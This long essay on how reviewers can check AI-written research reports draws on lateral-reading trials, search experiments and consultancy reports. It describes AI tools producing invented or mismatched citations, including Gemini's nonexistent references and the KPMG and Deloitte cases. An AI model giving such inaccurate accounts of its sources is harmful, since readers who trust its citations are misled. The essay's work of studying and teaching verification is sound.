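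Knowing which product wrote a report does help a reviewer estimate how much of it is right. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) used an AI checker on reports from several 2025 systems and judged 59 percent of Perplexity's statements right, compared with 77 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average Gemini report contained 87 checkable statements, of which the checker judged about 67 right and 4 wrong and could not settle 16. A reader who knows these averages still can't tell which four statements are wrong. Newer systems may well make fewer errors, but readers will have the same difficulty as long as there are any.

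AI reports also have the features that misled the historians. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one citation or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and trusted answers less when they checked the citations. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) describe a pilot study in which students praised a ChatGPT answer for its thoroughness, although it cited no sources.

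Polish and detail are both poor guides to accuracy. In *MiroEval* (2026), a test of deep research systems, well-written reports were only slightly more factual, and systems that made more statements tended to get a smaller share of them right. Gemini is an exception in *DeepResearchEval*, with the most statements and the highest share right. *DREAM* (2026) tested reasoning by producing two equally fluent reports on each of ten questions, one of them with flawed arguments. The flawed reports scored only about 9 percent lower on a standard automatic quality measure, and several scored higher than the sound ones. They scored about 40 percent lower on a measure designed to test reasoning. Both measures used automatic graders, so human readers might do better, though the historians' experience with the College suggests they might not.

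A reviewer can still investigate each cited source, much as the fact checkers investigated minimumwage.com. In the housing example, a search on the publisher of the pilot evaluation turned up an association of thermostat manufacturers. Ziv and Wineburg (2025) warn that AI answers mix credible outlets with Reddit threads, YouTube videos and blogs, so some sources will be weak.

But a source's good reputation tells a reviewer less about an AI-generated report than it did about the websites in the Stanford study. In *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, Laflen (2026) asked Gemini for a paper, with real sources, arguing that buildings should do away with stairs. It listed three references from respected public health and safety bodies. Only one existed as written, a World Health Organization report on disability, and that report doesn't recommend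 getting rid of stairs. Looking up the World Health Organization's excellent reputation would not have revealed the error.

Mismatches of this kind are probably a bigger problem now than disreputable or invented sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI assistants favor higher-ranked websites in their search results, and that only 1 to 2 percent of their citations were invented, though it looked at short answers with a handful of citations each. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by deep research systems and found that over 94 percent of the strongest models' links worked, but that factual accuracy was only 39 to 77 percent. Looking up the publisher therefore doesn't replace source tracing.

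Important claims need their own search, because a wrong detail can look ordinary. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, report that a chatbot put the British dead at the Battle of Lexington at "two or three", when there were none. Only someone who already knew the history would have noticed the error. Laflen's students had more success by comparing sources. They looked up which version of ChatGPT they were using and what it had been trained on, then compared its definitions of terms from electronic recycling with three to five others. Through this comparison, one student who had known neither term beforehand discovered that ChatGPT's definition of "end of use" actually described "end of life".

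Click restraint applies almost unchanged to AI-generated reports. A search on thermostat savings may well put the manufacturers' own pages first, followed by news stories that repeat the pilot's 12 percent figure. Ten such pages are still one piece of evidence, just as the historian learned nothing new from a page of results from minimumwage.com's own backers. Caulfield notes in *SIFT for AI* that AI search tools often link to a page about a study, so the study is two clicks away.

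Checking a report's claims takes far more time than judging a website. The fact checkers needed under three and a half minutes, on average, to find out who was behind minimumwage.com. A reviewer can look up a publisher once and use the answer wherever the report cites it, but has to check each claim separately. At five minutes each, the 87 statements in an average Gemini report would take over seven hours to check, and forty such reports would take 290 hours. Five minutes may be too low an estimate. Caulfield, who wrote a book with Wineburg on checking online information, once spent a long weekend fact-checking 50 claims from the MAHA report, a US government report on health. Caulfield had an AI system to help, and still advises against trying it.

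## Trials that taught people to check outside sources

Researchers have taught students the fact checkers' habit of leaving a page to check outside sources. They compared these students with classmates who took ordinary lessons to see how much the habit helps on its own.

### Six lessons in a school district

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested six one-hour lessons in a city school district's required high school government course. Teachers trained by the researchers gave the lessons to 271 students over three months, while another 228 students took the ordinary course. Wineburg (2023) identifies the district as Lincoln, Nebraska, in *Students Are Easily Duped Online. We Can Teach Them Better*.

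In the third lesson, the teacher shows the Against Malaria Foundation's website and judges it without leaving the site. Its .com address, plain design and red tabs asking for money could make a careful reader suspicious. Groups of students then search for the foundation's name and learn that it is a respected charity. The next example is a tweet from a doctor with over 280,000 followers, whom students could easily trust if they stayed on the page. A search shows that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned him three times about illegal claims for his products.

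Wineburg and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the course on 441 students. Because of that trial, they decided to teach fewer strategies and spend more of the time on lateral reading.

The students who were taught to check outside sources improved significantly more than the others. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that their scores doubled over the semester but still reached only half of the available points. They must have started with about a quarter.

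These scores mix several skills. Only one of the test's seven tasks, about a climate website with fossil-fuel sponsors, has lateral reading among its listed skills. In another, students judge whether a well-sourced Wikipedia entry is more trustworthy than a student essay on a college website. They could answer correctly by remembering what their teacher had said about Wikipedia.

Two smaller studies used the climate task and counted how many students left the website. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*, added four one-hour modules to a college nutrition course. Before the modules, 3 of the 87 students left the website to consult another source, and afterward 67 did. The modules used examples about nutrition, so the habit carried over to a new subject, climate. In *Measuring what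 matters*, a study of the test questions, 7 percent of 109 answers from one biology teacher's students showed lateral reading before five lessons, and 61 percent did afterward. Neither study had a control group, but taking the test twice is unlikely to explain changes this large.

Many of the students who left the page still misjudged it. Of the 67 nutrition students, only 36 correctly questioned the website's credibility. The other 31 decided it was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. Some of the biology students found that companies like Exxon Mobil had funded the organization, and counted this in its favor.

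A large relative increase can obscure how many students still don't check sources successfully. Wineburg cites a Canadian study in which seven hours of lessons produced a sixfold increase in the use of techniques like lateral reading. In the nutrition course the increase was 22-fold, but most students still did not reach a sound verdict by checking outside sources.

### Four problems in a college civics course

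Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, gave full marks only to students who both left the page and judged it correctly. They worked with first-year students at a large public university in the northeastern United States. Four instructors each taught at least one class with the new lessons and at least one without, which helps separate the effect of the lessons from that of the teacher. The classes with the new lessons had 136 students and the others had 94. The researchers compared whole classes rather than randomly assigning individual students, but the two groups' average scores beforehand were almost identical, at 1.21 and 1.22 out of 4.

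The course consisted of six class sessions and three online assignments. Students learned to investigate who published a claim, story or photograph, which was the Stanford fact checkers' first step. They also learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim and to find the original version of a story or photograph.

In weeks 3 and 10 of the semester, students judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasons. A student who searched outside the page but reached the wrong verdict or looked into something irrelevant got 3 points. The table shows how many students got the full 4 points.

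| Type of problem | Taught, before | Taught, after | Not taught, before | Not taught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.5% | 28.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Message from an interest group | 1.5% | 14.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Science or medical article | 2.2% | 24.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| News story | 2.2% | 43.7% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Before the lessons, 6 percent of the taught students got full marks on at least one problem. Afterward 61 percent did, but students averaged full marks on only about one problem in four. The 39 percent who got full marks on none had attempted slightly fewer homework assignments, an average of 1.8 compared with 2.2, though students who do their homework may also be the ones who attend class and pay attention.

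The weakest result was on the problem most like a sentence in an AI research report. In one version, students judged a tweet in which the campaign group MoveOn said that two out of three gun owners would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported background checks. The scoring accepted any level of trust except the highest and the lowest, so doing well depended mostly on investigating, which few students did.

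The test was easier than reviewing a report in one respect, because each problem was labeled by type, such as "fake news". The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap between the groups, because it relied on students' written explanations and only the taught classes had practiced this kind of exercise. A student who searched without mentioning it would have scored the same as one who never left the page.

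Students were poor judges of their own habits. Before the lessons, they said on average that they checked outside sources between "sometimes" and "often", but very few did so on the test. Their answers also didn't predict who would benefit from the lessons. Among students who took the lessons, those who later got full marks on at least one problem had reported no more checking beforehand than those who got full marks on none. An organization that asks its reviewers how often they check sources will probably learn little from their answers.

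### The average over 64 studies

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combines 64 controlled studies, with 17,120 participants in total, and compares lateral reading with three older methods. Sourcing means asking who wrote a document, when and why. Historical thinking also involves considering the document's context and comparing the document with others. Multiple document literacy focuses on combining several texts, which may disagree, into one account.

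The studies used different tests, so Fendt and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' $g$. It expresses the gap between the taught group's average score, $\bar{x}_T$, and the control group's, $\bar{x}_C$, in standard deviations:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_T + n_C) - 9}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the group sizes. The factor $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate the gap. The overall average was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, this places the average taught person above about 66 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if the lessons had no effect.

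| Group of results | $g$ | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 | −0.33 to 1.17 |
| **By method** | | | |
| Lateral reading | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| Historical thinking | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Sourcing | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 | −0.30 to 1.11 |
| Multiple document literacy | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.45 | −0.47 to 1.16 |
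| **By outcome, all methods** | | | |
| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.72 | −0.27 to 1.31 |
| Search behavior | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.68 | −0.42 to 1.43 |
| Reasoning | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 | −0.36 to 1.19 |
| Credibility judgments | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.40 | −0.28 to 0.87 |

The two intervals answer different questions. A confidence interval shows how precisely the studies pin down the average effect. If researchers could repeat the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true average. A prediction interval shows where the effect in one new study of the same kind would probably fall. It is wider because it also includes the variance $V$ of the true effects, meaning how much they differ from one another:

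$$\text{CI} = \hat{g} \pm t \cdot SE, \qquad \text{PI} = \hat{g} \pm t\sqrt{SE^2 + V}$$

For lateral reading, the average $\hat{g}$ is 0.55, its standard error $SE$ is 0.10, $V$ is 0.18, and the multiplier $t$ is about 2.02. The confidence interval extends 0.20 on either side of the average, and the prediction interval about 0.88. More studies would shrink the standard error but not the differences between courses.

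An organization that trains its reviewers gets the effect of one course, so it should use the prediction interval for planning. On the same figures, and again assuming that effects follow a bell curve, about one new lateral reading course in ten would fail to improve people's performance or would make it worse.

Lateral reading has the highest average of the four methods, but its lead is uncertain. Only 14 of the 64 studies taught it. Fendt and colleagues compared it with the other three methods combined and got a p-value of 0.093. If the methods worked equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about 9 percent of the time. They count p-values below 0.10 as significant, while most psychologists require values below 0.05.

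The results by outcome fit what happened in the nutrition course. People seem to learn to search more easily than they learn to use what they find. Across all methods, search behavior improved by 0.51 and credibility judgments by 0.29. In their discussion, Fendt and colleagues describe the effects on the four outcomes as comparable, but their test found a significant difference between these two (p = 0.044).

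Two other findings are relevant to training professional reviewers. Participants who had already graduated gained the most, with a $g$ of 0.78, but that average comes from only six results. Longer lateral reading courses also seemed to work better, with each additional 100 minutes associated with a gain of about 0.10. This estimate comes from comparing different studies, so the longer courses may also have been better in other ways.

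Fendt and colleagues left out studies that taught people only to assess claims, so their averages are mainly evidence about judging sources. But a reviewer of an AI research report spends much of the time assessing claims.

### Whether unpublished studies would lower the average

Researchers publish studies with disappointing results less often than successful ones, which can inflate the average effect across published studies. Fendt and colleagues consider such publication bias unlikely in their collection because small studies did not report noticeably larger effects than big ones, and the estimated number of missing studies was zero.

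Another correction did lower the overall average, from 0.42 to 0.36. This result isn't very stable, because a closely related calculation gave 0.62, higher than the uncorrected figure. Fendt and colleagues caution that all such corrections have severe limitations.

The discovery rates are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. The observed discovery rate, the share of the collected results that are statistically significant, was 51 percent. The expected discovery rate estimates what that share would be if every result researchers obtained were available. A method called z-curve calculates it from how far the significant results clear the threshold for significance. If many only just clear it, the studies were probably too weak to produce significant results often, so there should be many nonsignificant results as well. The estimate was 16 percent. Without selective publication the two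 rates should be similar, but their 95 percent intervals, 45 to 57 percent and 6 to 32 percent, don't overlap.

Taken literally, this gap means that many results are missing from the collection. Of every 100 results in it, 51 are significant. If those 51 are 16 percent of all the results researchers obtained, the total is about 319, and 219 are missing. Even at 32 percent, the top of the interval, about 59 would be missing.

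The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests, because the 246 results come from only 64 studies and many of the results are therefore related. Some of the missing results may also be extra measurements that researchers left out of published papers, rather than whole unpublished studies. Still, a gap this wide is evidence of selective reporting, and 0.36 seems a safer figure for the average than 0.42. That average covers all four methods, so it can't be used to work out how far to lower the 0.55 for lateral reading.

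### A national trial, and how long training lasts

A large trial of adults outside the classroom points to smaller gains. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized study of 2,666 people, a representative sample of adults in Germany. One intervention taught lateral reading as a way to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another taught people to search for evidence on a specific claim. The study compared each intervention with a control group.

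Both interventions slightly improved discernment, the ability to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Both groups also appeared to search for information more. The lateral reading group came to trust untrustworthy sources less, while the claim-searching group came to trust trustworthy sources more.

Two weeks later, the taught groups no longer differed measurably from the control group. The taught participants had not necessarily forgotten what they learned. Discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, so the untaught participants may have caught up, perhaps because the first test made them more careful. Whatever the reason, people who went without the training did about as well, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for it.

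The content of the training also matters. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*, an online experiment with 1,336 people, compared lessons on warning signs in the text, such as unusual formatting, with lessons on consulting outside sources. The first group became more skeptical of both true and false news, while the second believed false news less and true news more. A reviewer who becomes equally skeptical of everything is no better at finding the wrong sentences in a report. AI research reports also contain few of the warning signs taught in such lessons.

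Longer courses may leave more behind. In Rwanda and Kenya, researchers tested a course of ten lessons, spread over a school term, on judging claims about medical treatments. In Rwanda, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* found that 58.2 percent of the taught students passed a test at the end of the term and 50.5 percent passed a year later, compared with about 19 percent of the control group both times. In Kenya, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports a similar decline, from 61.7 to 53.2 percent. (More than a quarter of the Kenyan students did not take the later test, and they may have been weaker students.)

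Most of what those students learned therefore lasted a year. But the course taught concepts for thinking about health claims, and students passed if they answered at least half of the questions correctly. Someone can remember for a year why a treatment needs a comparison group and still not look for one. It is still unclear whether the habit of leaving a page to check other sources lasts that long. Brodsky and colleagues tested their students only about two weeks after the last class session on the method, and call for research on longer periods.

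### Training people to review AI reports

No published trial appears to have taught people to use lateral reading on long AI research reports, but there are lessons that use shorter AI output. In the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, students use lateral reading to investigate statements from a chatbot. In Common Sense's *How to SIFT with AI*, students apply Caulfield's fact-checking method to an AI-written article with realistic sources and citations. Both are lesson plans, which teachers can use without anyone measuring whether they work.

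The experiment in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) comes closer. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of using AI in class. One group used it freely, and another had to work on each task alone before consulting it. The third had to check the AI's output against lecture notes and other course materials, and justify what they kept. This third group practiced checking AI output, but the course supplied the materials, so students did not have to find outside sources or decide which to trust.

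General instruction about AI does not seem to be enough to protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions one group saw. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but physicians were still vulnerable to the errors after taking it.

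An organization that wants to train reviewers has to borrow from trials on websites and news, where participants already knew which item to judge. A reviewer of an AI research report with 87 checkable statements has to choose which ones to check, and none of the lessons in those trials teach that. Reviewers should practice on whole reports in which nobody has marked the doubtful sentences.

The practice should continue after the search, because many of the nutrition students went wrong at that stage. In the housing example, a trainee might find the later thermostat trial but still keep the 12 percent figure because both studies found a saving. An instructor who looked only at the browser history would find nothing wrong with the check. The trainee also has to explain why the trial with a comparison group deserves more weight, and rewrite the sentence to reflect that.

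The organization will also have to measure the results itself, preferably with planted errors, since reviewers' own accounts of their habits are unreliable. This takes more errors than it might expect. Suppose ten reviewers each read reports containing ten planted errors before the training and ten different ones afterward, and their detection rate rises from 30 to 40 percent. The standard error of that difference is

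$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} \approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 percentage points. If the training had done nothing, a difference of ten points in one direction or the other would still occur about one time in seven. With forty planted errors per reviewer each time, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (Reviewers differ in skill and errors differ in difficulty, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.) Some reviewers should take both tests and get the training only afterward, because the untrained groups improved in both Schroter's trial and the German one.

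## Experiments in which searching online raised belief in false news

The lateral reading courses taught people to leave a page and how to choose among the sources they found. Public advice often covers only the first step. In 2021 the US Surgeon General's office told people who doubted a health claim to type it into a search engine and see whether a credible source had verified it, according to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, and in all five of their experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false news.

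### How the experiments worked

Aslett and colleagues wanted stories that were still spreading, so fact-checking sites had seldom covered them yet. On each day of a study, they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of five groups of outlets: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, and low-quality outlets that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or had no clear leaning. In four of the experiments, Americans recruited online judged the articles within two or three days of publication.

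Professional fact checkers, usually five per article, rated the same articles. Their most common rating determined whether an article counted as true or as one of the false or misleading articles (both called "false" from here on). According to an earlier draft of the paper, *Do Your Own Research*, all but two of the false articles came from low-quality outlets.

Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. The search group first had to look for evidence from another source, using a search engine or a website they trusted on the subject. They were asked to find the best evidence available, but if they found nothing from a trusted source, they were to look for relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". That is poor advice, though the effects were similar in a further experiment that left out some of the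 instructions.

| Study | Design | People who judged false articles | Rated them true without searching | Rated them true after searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, new articles | 1,748 | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, new articles | 1,010 | 32% | 39% |
| 3 | As study 2, but months after publication | 982 | 37% | 43% |
| 4 | As study 2, articles on COVID-19 | 386 | 34% | 40% |
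| 5 | Separate groups, with browser data | 1,072 | not reported | 10.7 points higher |

The first study recruited 3,006 people, some of whom saw only true articles. Its headline result, a 19 percent increase in belief, is a relative figure. The draft gives the starting level as 30 percent, and searching added 5.7 percentage points. So out of every 100 judgments of a false article, about six more were wrong, and 64 people in 100 still did not call the article true. (The starting levels for studies 2 to 4 are calculated from the published relative increases.)

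Nieman Lab's *Asking people to "do the research" on fake news stories* (2024) lists the results of the first four studies as 19, 17.6, 18 and 20 percent and remarks on how consistent they are. But the 17.6 percent, from study 2, measures something different from the other three figures. The comparable figure for that study is 22 percent. Of the people in study 2 who had correctly called an article false, 17.6 percent changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8 percent of those who had first believed an article changed their answer to "false".

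Studies 2 to 4 had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so some of the change in ratings may come from being asked again. Study 5 had separate groups, but 62 percent of the search group dropped out, compared with 20 percent of the control group. Aslett and colleagues found no important differences between the people who remained in the two groups.

The fact checkers also often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The search effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. Joel Breakstone, who develops lateral reading lessons, told Scientific American that some of the findings might therefore reflect confusing articles rather than bad search results. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose label would stay the same if one fact checker changed their mind, belief still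 rose, but the rise was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they checked.

### What the searchers saw

In study 5, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results on each search page. Aslett and colleagues graded the sites with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news outlets from 0 to 100 and treat anything below 60 as unreliable. Among people who searched about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable site, versus 15 percent of those who searched about a true one.

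Belief rose mainly among people who got low-quality search results. Searchers believed false articles more often than the control group did when at least a tenth of their links led to unreliable sites. Those whose links all led to sites scoring above 85 believed false articles about as often as the control group, so good results apparently prevented the increase but didn't make people better at rejecting false articles. The results weren't randomly assigned, though, and people who were already inclined to believe a story may have typed queries that brought up worse pages.

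One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries that put "engineered" before "famine", 63 percent returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered". Reputable outlets write about hunger and food prices but have little reason to use the longer phrase, so a search for it favors pages that present the story as true. Low-quality outlets also often reuse each other's articles, so a searcher can find several sites that seem to confirm the claim but are all repeating it.

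Nieman Lab reports that Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches that turn up little or nothing. The few pages that exist then fill the results. Some publishers exploit this by coining a phrase and encouraging readers to search for it.

About 9 percent of queries on false articles were just the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77 percent returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other queries. Part of the gap arises because searching for a headline usually finds the article itself, but with the original article excluded, the figures were still 57 and 18 percent. Because so few people copied the headline or address, these searches accounted for only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site.

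Using even part of a headline's wording in a search seems to matter too. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, reanalyzed 765 queries from study 5. People who ended up believing a false article had used more of the headline's words and kept using them in later queries, while those who rejected it had started with fewer and moved further from the headline as they went on. The people who rejected it also searched slightly more, averaging 1.8 queries against 1.5.

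This was hard to turn into advice. Elsweiler and colleagues gave 200 people a misleading article and a search page, which showed most of them one of four tips. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the search results. Of the people told to use their own words, 55 percent recognized the article as false, compared with 60 percent of those who got no tip. People told to read all the search results before writing a query, which is close to click restraint, did best at 78 percent, but each group had only about 40 people, so their higher score could be due to chance.

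### Searching raised belief in true news as well

Aslett and colleagues also measured belief in true articles. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who rated an article true.

| Study | False articles | True articles, low-quality outlets | True articles, mainstream outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2 | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 (not significant) |
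| 3 | +6.6 | +11.5 | about 0 |
| 4 | +6.7 | +8.5 | about 0 |
| 5 | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

Belief in mainstream articles had less room to rise, because 65 to 80 percent of people already believed them without searching. For other articles, searching mostly made people more likely to rate a story as true, whether or not it was. Finding other pages on the same subject may reassure people that the story is true.

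Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how many of the stories are true. Most statements in an AI research report are probably right, so a reviewer who is reassured by a search will usually be right, but could still approve every false statement.

### The reply from advocates of lateral reading

Breakstone responds that people need to learn how to search and what to search for. Aslett's participants looked for evidence about a claim, while lateral reading usually begins with who is behind the claim. In The Conversation's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking*, Wineburg reports that 3,488 students at Georgia State University took 150 minutes of lateral reading lessons over a semester, and that their scores rose by 18 percent from the first test to the last.

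The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Aslett and colleagues point out that lateral reading courses teach much more than their instructions did, and they call the spread of such teaching an interesting step that needs more testing. The German trial, which trained people in searching, did not find that searching raised belief in false news. But Aslett's participants did have instructions to look for good evidence and trusted sources. They lacked a way to tell which sources deserved trust, and people can still get this wrong after several hours of lessons, as the nutrition students did.

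### Later studies, and answers written by AI

Other studies have produced mixed results. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), 183 participants judged six news items before and after searching. In relative terms, their success rate rose by 69 percent on true items and fell by 16 percent on false ones. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search, with the average rating of the content falling from an already low 2.2 to 1.9.

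Searching also helped in a study by Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, which compared it with help from AI. People who searched for themselves judged 73.2 percent of claims correctly, compared with 59.1 percent for a group that read unrelated news and 84.0 percent for those who received an AI-written verdict with its sources. Professional fact-checkers had already checked nearly all the claims, so there was usually an authoritative answer that the AI and the searchers could find. Most false stories never get one, which may be why searching still raised belief in false news in Aslett's third study, even months after the stories were published.

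The benefit of the AI verdicts did not carry over to new claims. Ten days later, without tools, the people who had received the verdicts scored 60.8 percent on such claims, about the same as the 61.4 percent scored by the group that had read unrelated news. Those who had searched for themselves scored 77.1 percent, but Churina and colleagues recruited that group separately and fewer than half came back, so those who did may have been more motivated. A month-long study of a chatbot with web search, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), also found no lasting gain in skill.

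No published experiment appears to have repeated Aslett's design with AI summaries at the top of the search results. Such summaries can be wrong. When Churina and colleagues tried ten claims on several tools, Perplexity incorrectly confirmed a viral hoax, while ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode correctly rejected it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that the summaries are also hard to study because they differ between users and change often. A reviewer who relies on a summary should open the pages it links to and save a copy, since the same query may produce a different answer for a colleague.

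### How to tell whether sources are independent

AI research reports contain few phrases like "engineered famine", but they contain obscure figures that only a handful of pages mention. For example, an estimate of a niche market's size may come from a single press release that a dozen websites have copied. A search for the figure would then seem to confirm it, even if nobody planned this.

A simple calculation shows how much difference copying makes. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds $O_0$ that a figure is right, and that a source with its own data is $L$ times as likely to report the figure if it is right as if it is wrong. After $k$ independent sources have reported it, the odds are

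$$O = O_0 \times L^k$$

With even odds at the start and $L = 4$, one source makes the figure 80 percent likely to be right, and two independent sources make it 94 percent likely. Ten would put the odds at over a million to one. But if the other nine pages copied the first without checking it, $k$ is still 1 and the probability stays at 80 percent.

To find $k$, the reviewer has to trace each page back to whoever collected the data. Links and credits often lead there directly. Where they are missing, the same sentence or oddly precise number on more than one page suggests copying. A shared mistake is stronger evidence, because two people working separately seldom make the same unusual error. Publication dates can then show which page came first.

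Pages with different authors and publishers aren't necessarily independent either, because two teams may have analyzed the same data. It helps to ask which pages would be wrong if the original measurement were wrong. Those pages count as one source.

In the housing example, suppose ten pages repeat the pilot's figure of 12 percent and one page reports the later trial's 3 percent. If the pilot's gas meters had been faulty, all ten pages would be wrong, but the 3 percent would be unaffected because the later trial measured different homes with different meters. The ten pages therefore count as one source against the later trial, which is the stronger of the two.

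The reviewer would be more likely to find that trial by searching twice. Searching for the report's exact sentence is a good way to find where a figure came from and who has copied it. The other search, for independent evidence, should leave out both the figure and the report's wording. For example, "thermostat gas use trial comparison group" could bring up a study whatever its result.

The same test applies when a second AI system gives the same answer as the first. Both answers may come from the pilot, or one may come from a news story about it. The reviewer should compare their sources before treating the second answer as confirmation.

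## Consultancy reports published with invented references

Checking whether a cited source exists usually takes a minute or two, while tracing a figure back to the people who measured it can take hours. In 2025 and 2026, journalists and outside investigators found false references in publications from all of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The KPMG case is especially useful because the investigators published a verdict on every reference.

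### KPMG's 45 references

KPMG's *Total Experience* describes how companies around the world serve their customers with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) dates the report to October 28, 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published on June 12, 2026, examined the report's references. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, so it profits from findings like these. But it printed all 45 references with its reasons, and anyone can repeat the check.

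GPTZero had found the report through an automated search. According to Fortune (2026), its software looks for each reference on the open web and in academic databases. It flagged most of the 45. An in-house expert then tried to find the real source behind each one, which took some guesswork because KPMG generally gave a title, publisher and year but no web address. The expert also judged whether each source supported the case study that cited it. The table combines the two sets of verdicts.

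| Verdict on the reference | References | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to identify | 12 | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 14 |

The expert found a probable real source for all 16 references in that row, although "hallucination" suggests that the source is imaginary. KPMG's references were mostly garbled. Forty of the 45 had a false title, and many also had the wrong author or date. One cited "Advancing AI with Azure OpenAI Service" by the Dutch telecoms company KPN. The closest match is a Microsoft page about KPN with a different title. KPMG used the reference as evidence about AI agents, but the agents on the page are human employees.

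GPTZero does not separate its verdicts clearly. It lists the same two faults, a wrong title and a wrong author, for neighboring references about Octopus Energy and a Manchester health service, but calls only the first a hallucination. Three of the five references it labels as existing have a wrong author or year. The number of false titles is therefore more informative than the number of hallucinations.

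The Financial Times verified the findings and asked the organizations concerned about KPMG's claims. Swissinfo reprinted the article as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The Swiss bank UBS called the description of its AI agents "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said the claims about it were "not accurate", and Transport for London called those about it "misleading". KPMG took the report off its websites while it investigated how the report came to be published. A spokesman said the firm expects its people to validate content and verify sources when they use AI. The article does not report whether anyone did so here, but GPTZero suspects that nobody did.

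### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte's final report on a computer system that the Australian government uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments, dated July 4, 2025, cited books that do not exist. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, said he had raised the alarm, according to Newsday (2025). On August 22, seven weeks after the report's date, a journalist emailed the government a list of errors. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released the email.

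The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that she never wrote them. It also included an article attributed to Terry Carney, who had published an article in the same journal issue, but with a different title.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance has released. Before delivering the report, staff gave AI tools the full source list and draft citations and asked the tools to complete the citations in the required style. Staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte investigated after the journalist's email and confirmed that the tools had introduced errors into the citations.

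These errors arose during formatting, after the research was over. Someone who had checked every source in an earlier draft would have missed them, so a reviewer should check the references in the final version. The same could happen to an AI research report if someone used another AI system to turn its accurate links into endnotes.

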